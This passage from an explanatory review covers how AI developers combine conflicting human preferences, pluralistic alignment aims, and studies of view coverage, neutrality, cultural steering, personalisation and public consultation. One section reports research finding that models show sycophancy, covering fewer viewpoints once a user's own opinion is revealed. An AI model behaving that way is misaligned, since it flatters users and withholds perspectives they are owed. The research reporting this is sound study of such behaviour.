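In these tests, the priorities mattered much less after training. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, each measure of how well the trained models predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. Choosing comparisons with the method instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points. So the results support asking people about cases where the AI guesses poorly, but give little evidence that favouring a group in data collection makes the finished system serve it better.

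Even a perfect representation of everybody's preferences would not ensure their welfare, because the developer would still have to decide what a single system should do when those preferences conflict.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately instead of accepting the one built into the training formula. One proposal is to have a panel rank the answers to each prompt, combine the rankings by a stated rule, and train the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers then simulate a representative sample of the people affected and use a published formula to combine the predicted ratings. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make systems fairer, catch mistakes that a narrower group would miss, and win wider public acceptance.

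These proposals have drawbacks. Predicting ratings from people's characteristics means recording them, which could expose raters to more pressure, and the predictions may be poor for small groups. Conitzer and colleagues also worry that a company could use corrections for bias in raters' answers to remove inconvenient feedback.

A stated rule is at least open to objection, and the tenancy agreement shows what people would be objecting to.

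| Rule | Language it chooses | What gives a person's claim weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | Legal | Being one more person on that side |
| Highest average welfare | Plain | How much the person stands to gain or lose |
| Worst-served group first | Plain | Belonging to the group that would get least |
| Equal weight for each group | A tie | Belonging to a smaller group |

The view that all raters should count the same is a reason to pool their comparisons, while the view that need matters more is a reason not to. Conitzer and colleagues note that elections normally treat voters as interchangeable, but that developers might reasonably give more weight to experienced raters, or less to people who copy one another. Who should count as a voter is also disputable, because AI systems affect young children and animals, who would need somebody to speak for them.

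Experiments can show what each rule does, but they cannot settle which is best without a measure of success, and choosing that measure raises the same moral question. In Ding and colleagues' test, equal weights did better for the average person and double weight did better for the priority group. A developer must decide whose score matters most before calling either setting better.

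## Systems that represent more than one set of values

Any rule that combines raters' preferences into one ranking leaves some raters with answers they voted against. Developers can partly avoid this by building a system that presents several views or gives different people different answers. Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for training or designing AI systems to represent differing human values instead of one merged set.

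### Three aims and one question

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, divide the idea into three aims.

1. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
2. Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion, a political outlook or the views of a group.
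3. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the people in some population give it.

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current car access.

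| Aim | What the system does with the question |
|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three positions in one answer |
| Steerable | Is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, and argues consistently from that priority |
| Distributional | Picks a position each time, choosing broad expansion about 50 times in 100, exemptions 30 times and current access 20 times |

The right aim depends on the task. A council that wants to try out a survey before paying for one needs a distributional system. The same system would be a poor fit for a resident who wants advice, because one time in five it would simply tell her to keep the cars. One system may also be unable to meet every aim, since one that always explains all three positions cannot match how often people hold each of them.

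Presenting more views does not always improve an answer. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that appear in the answer, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people hold. Suppose people in the city hold three views, and an answer explains two of them, broad expansion and exemptions, along with a ban on all private cars that nobody supports. Its coverage and validity are both two-thirds. Removing the ban would not change coverage, so a developer who measured only coverage would have no reason to remove it.

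### Whose answers are the reference

Besides choosing an aim, designers must also choose whose preferences the system should represent. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds of reference: a whole population, a country or region used for comparison, and a subgroup such as women or people over 60. They show why the choice matters with an invented question that has two answers, A and B, and a population split into two equal halves.

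| Group | People who choose A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 80% | 20% |
| Second half | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the whole population exactly, because 80% and 20% average to 50% in either order. Total variation distance, a common measure of error, is half the sum of the gaps across all the answers. It is 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each half. If the halves were women and men, a developer who checked only the overall figure would not see that the system had given each sex the other's opinions.

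Checking every subgroup is harder than it sounds, because combining categories soon leaves too few people for a reliable average.

Wu and Bodhwani found 70 relevant works, of which 29 specified both an aim and a group of real people to compare the system with. These 29 covered 38 combinations of aim and group, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. All four Overton cases used a whole population. None of the studies tested whether a system covers the views that people in a particular country, or women, consider reasonable. The count depends on their search and criteria, but the gap is plausible, since researchers would have to ask each group separately which views it considers reasonable.

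### Do systems present the range of views?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 Americans, sampled to represent the country by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person wrote their own view on three questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's answer represented it. Participants also voted on statements by other participants, and the researchers used these votes to group people with similar views. A model counted as covering a view if the people who held it gave its answer an average rating of at least 4.

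On gun control, the researchers found six views. An answer that covered only two of them, stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33, even though it represented about two-thirds of the participants.

The eight models scored 0.39 on average, where 1 means that they covered every view. A model that covered one view per question would have scored 0.17. Combining the best of the eight answers for each view would have raised the score to 0.69, so some views were missing from every model's answers. When the researchers weighted views by the number of people who held them, seven of the eight models scored lower than a system that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

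About 60 people answered each question, so a view with 5% support came from about three people. This makes the scores for rare views unreliable, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain how far all eight models fell short. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and immigration. Each participant gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each. The prompts came from posts on Reddit, some neutral and some heated. Five newer models wrote default answers. One of them, GPT-5.4, was also asked to write an answer for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The table shows average approval,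 where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, each side approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than of an answer that took its own side. This is good evidence that people who disagree about an issue can approve of the same answer. Some objections were strong, however. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying there were no other perspectives to consider.

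People may approve of an answer that leaves out their own view. The balanced answers had two sides, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views on gun control, so a two-sided answer on that topic could leave some of them out.

The AI companies' own work comes closest to Overton pluralism. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. Stray and colleagues say that AI companies responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. They criticise OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for keeping the details of their tests private, considering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and not asking people to rate the answers. A model could pass such a test and still present only one side of an argument about caste in India or language in Malaysia.

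Companies could also train models to cover more views rather than instructing them to. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) combines a general model with several smaller ones, each trained on a particular community's writing. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives by itself. Either approach can omit a view that is missing from its training material.

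### Can a system speak for a stated group?

Developers often test steering by asking a model to answer survey questions as a person from some country would, then comparing its answers with real answers from that country. The results depend heavily on how they ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its wording, neither of which changes the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the question format for a cultural difference.

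Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. With an ordinary prompt, the distance between the models' answers and the human ones was 6.1 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had improved using real answers, the ratio fell to 1.9. Asking people in Brazil would therefore have been a better guide to opinion in Nigeria than asking a model to answer as a Nigerian. Part of this gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which tend to lie close together.

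Their last experiment concerns a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries, and it showed clear preferences when it had to favour one side. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. Bigman and Gray had found something similar with people.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* repeats this kind of test with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compares the differences between models with the noise in each model's answers, which combines random variation and variation caused by rewording the prompt. The noise was larger than the differences in 49 of 117 model-question pairs. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the Inglehart-Welzel map, about as far as real countries lie from one another. The test is demanding because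 even a little noise will exceed the differences between models that closely resemble each other. With a neutral prompt, every model that could be placed still fell on the self-expressive half of the map. The models' general lean is therefore well supported, but their exact positions are not.

Training models to follow instructions may make them harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the next item from a set of examples, such as a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. Models trained to follow instructions were significantly less accurate than the versions without that training in 35 of 76 comparisons, and more accurate in 7. The researchers suspect that training on tasks with one right answer gives models strong habits that a few examples cannot override.

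As a remedy, the researchers also trained models on many tasks with more than one valid answer, including individuals' survey responses and ratings. After this training, the model Qwen3 correctly predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey 44% of the time, compared with 41% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Its probabilities improved much more than its accuracy, because the ordinary version often gave high probability to wrong answers. Better probabilities matter more for representing a population than for guessing one person's answer.

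### Matching a population

Training on feedback can also move a model's answers further from a population's. The roadmap by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues measures the distance between a model's spread of answers and the public's before and after such training, where 0 is an exact match and 1 is no overlap. For Americans, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. Training with a reward model pushes a system toward the highest-scoring answer, and does little to preserve an answer that 20% of people prefer.

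A close match to each country can still misrepresent the differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four openly available models simulate survey respondents and measured how far each country's answers lay from the average of all the countries. They then expressed this as a percentage:

preservation = (average distance from the centre, simulated) / (average distance from the centre, real) × 100

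A figure below 100% means that the simulation flattens national differences, and a figure above 100% means that it exaggerates them. Telling a model only which country the person lived in produced figures from 184% to 501%. Giving each simulated person a detailed profile usually came closest to each country's real answers, but it flattened the differences between countries, with figures from 14% to 59%.

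These results are compatible because national differences are small compared with the models' errors. On the World Values Survey questions, erasing every difference between the countries would add an error only about 9% as large as the models' typical error, so it would hardly change standard measures of accuracy. The detailed profiles may have caused the flattening, since the researchers drew simulated people's traits from the same list for every country. This made a simulated Kenyan as likely as a simulated German to have any given belief.

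Chae and colleagues point out that preservation measures only the size of the differences. A model that swapped the answers of India and Germany, the same mistake as the reversed halves in Wu and Bodhwani's example, would still score 100%. Chae and colleagues' test was also small, with six questions about values in six countries and a personality questionnaire in three. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also reports flattening. The models it tested placed all countries close together near the middle of nearly every scale.

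### Personalisation and its limits

A developer could avoid group labels by adapting the system to each user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as steerable pluralism, because the system follows one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as separate. A system might predict each person's preferences accurately but be unable to describe what the rest of the population thinks.

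In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue that a personalised system can be more useful, give people more control over the technology they use, and serve people whose tastes differ from the average. It also has to collect private information, may encourage dependence, and can confirm prejudices or divide people further. They propose limits at three levels. Laws set what no system may do, companies add their own rules, and users can adjust the system only within both. This division is sensible, but it leaves most of the disputed questions to laws and company rules, where one rule again has to cover many people.

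There is some evidence that revealing a user's opinion to a system narrows what it tells them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the range of points people made in online discussions. When the prompt revealed what the user believed, the models covered fewer of those points. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

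A fully personalised system could give each resident a pleasing answer about the car-free streets. A shopkeeper who opposes the scheme might then never hear why a neighbour who uses a wheelchair wants exemptions instead. The city would still need to decide what to do with the streets.

### Asking the public

Some projects ask the public what principles a system should follow, rather than asking them to judge its answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the country in age, gender, income and region, used the online platform Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution for the model. About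 half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

They then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and religion. These results show that a company can use public input without making its model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model adopted the public's values because, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues note, nobody directly tested whether it represented more views.

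The method also selected for agreement. Participants disagreed about whether a system should put the common good before individual rights, so neither position became a principle. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that a collective constitution need not preserve disagreement.

To consult the public about its Model Spec, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank four possible answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects and to explain their choices (*Collective Alignment*, 2025). One of OpenAI's models ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec, some of which it adopted. In Coyne's terms, the participants were sources of evidence rather than an authority, because OpenAI decided which of their objections to accept. They could also rank only the answers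 they were given.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps people write a joint statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, a study of more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. It works in stages:

1. The members of a small group each write an opinion on a question of public policy.
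2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose the best ones.
4. The members rank these drafts and criticise the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and the members choose among them.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together during the process. The revised statements included points from members who had dissented. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version in *Fine-tuning Language Models to Find Agreement among Humans with Diverse Preferences*. When they secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to reject the result.

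The Habermas Machine comes closest to letting participants decide for themselves, but it produces a statement, which developers would still have to turn into chatbot behaviour. Five people may agree on a statement about immigration because it is vague enough for each to read it differently. The method also depends on people saying what they think, and groups used to being punished for speaking openly may be unwilling to do so.

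### Fair procedures instead of true values

None of these projects tried to discover which values are correct, and Gabriel (2020) argues that this is the right approach. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair after reflection, rather than to find the true moral theory. His argument depends on reasonable pluralism, Rawls's observation that free people who reason carefully still disagree. Even if a company found the true theory, most people could not check it, and by building it into machines the company would impose its view on everyone who disagreed.

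Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. People may already agree on some, such as basic human rights, although for different reasons. They could choose principles behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Or they could combine their views through democratic methods.

Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested the second approach in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. More than 2,500 people took part in experiments based on a game of harvesting trees, in which some players had better fields than others. They chose whether an AI assistant should help the group harvest as much as possible or help the worst-off player. People who did not know which field they would get were more likely to choose help for the worst-off player, and many kept that choice after learning their position.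 The experiments show that a procedure can change which principle people choose, but a low-stakes game is weak evidence of what people would accept about religion or family life.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two common targets for alignment, the user's intentions and the standard of being helpful, honest and harmless, leave too much undecided when an AI system's actions affect several people. If a landlord who wants to sell asks an assistant to write to a tenant who wants to stay, following the landlord's intentions ignores the tenant, and the standard of harmlessness does not settle how to balance their interests. Gabriel and Keeling also object that neither target gives the people affected a reason to accept what the system does. They propose that systems follow principles produced by fair processes. These principles would differ between uses, and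 developers could justify them to everyone affected.

A critic can reply that every procedure already contains values, because the choice of participants, the wording of the questions and the voting rule all affect the result. *Collective Constitutional AI*, for example, kept only the statements with broad support, which favors agreement over strong conviction. Even the idea that everyone's claim deserves equal consideration is a moral one, and someone who believes that scripture settles moral questions may see no reason to put them to a vote.

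Defenders of fair procedures can accept this. They only need to claim that people who disagree about abortion or religion are more likely to agree on how to choose a shared rule than on the rule itself. That seems right for many disputes, but not for those where one side denies that the other should have a say, as when men in a community reject women's votes. Giving women an equal vote there means taking a side, and Gabriel's approach depends on being willing to do so.

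A related problem is how to handle views that a system should not promote. The roadmap by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues counts an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and allows extra restrictions for safety. Suppose 30% of a population thinks a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job. That view would count as reasonable because enough people hold it. An Overton system would present it as one of several positions, a steerable system would argue for it on request, and a distributional system would give it as its own answer about 30% of the time.

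Excluding an answer that some of the population gives requires a moral standard that does not come from the population's answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues acknowledge that any boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers can be subjective, and warn that a badly drawn one produces false balance, in which weak positions appear as strong as good ones. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they say current models struggle to do this.

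Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. A tool that predicts survey results should report the 30% accurately, since hiding it would mislead anyone trying to change it. But an assistant advising a woman who has been offered a job can tell her both that many of her neighbours would expect her to ask her husband and that the decision is hers.
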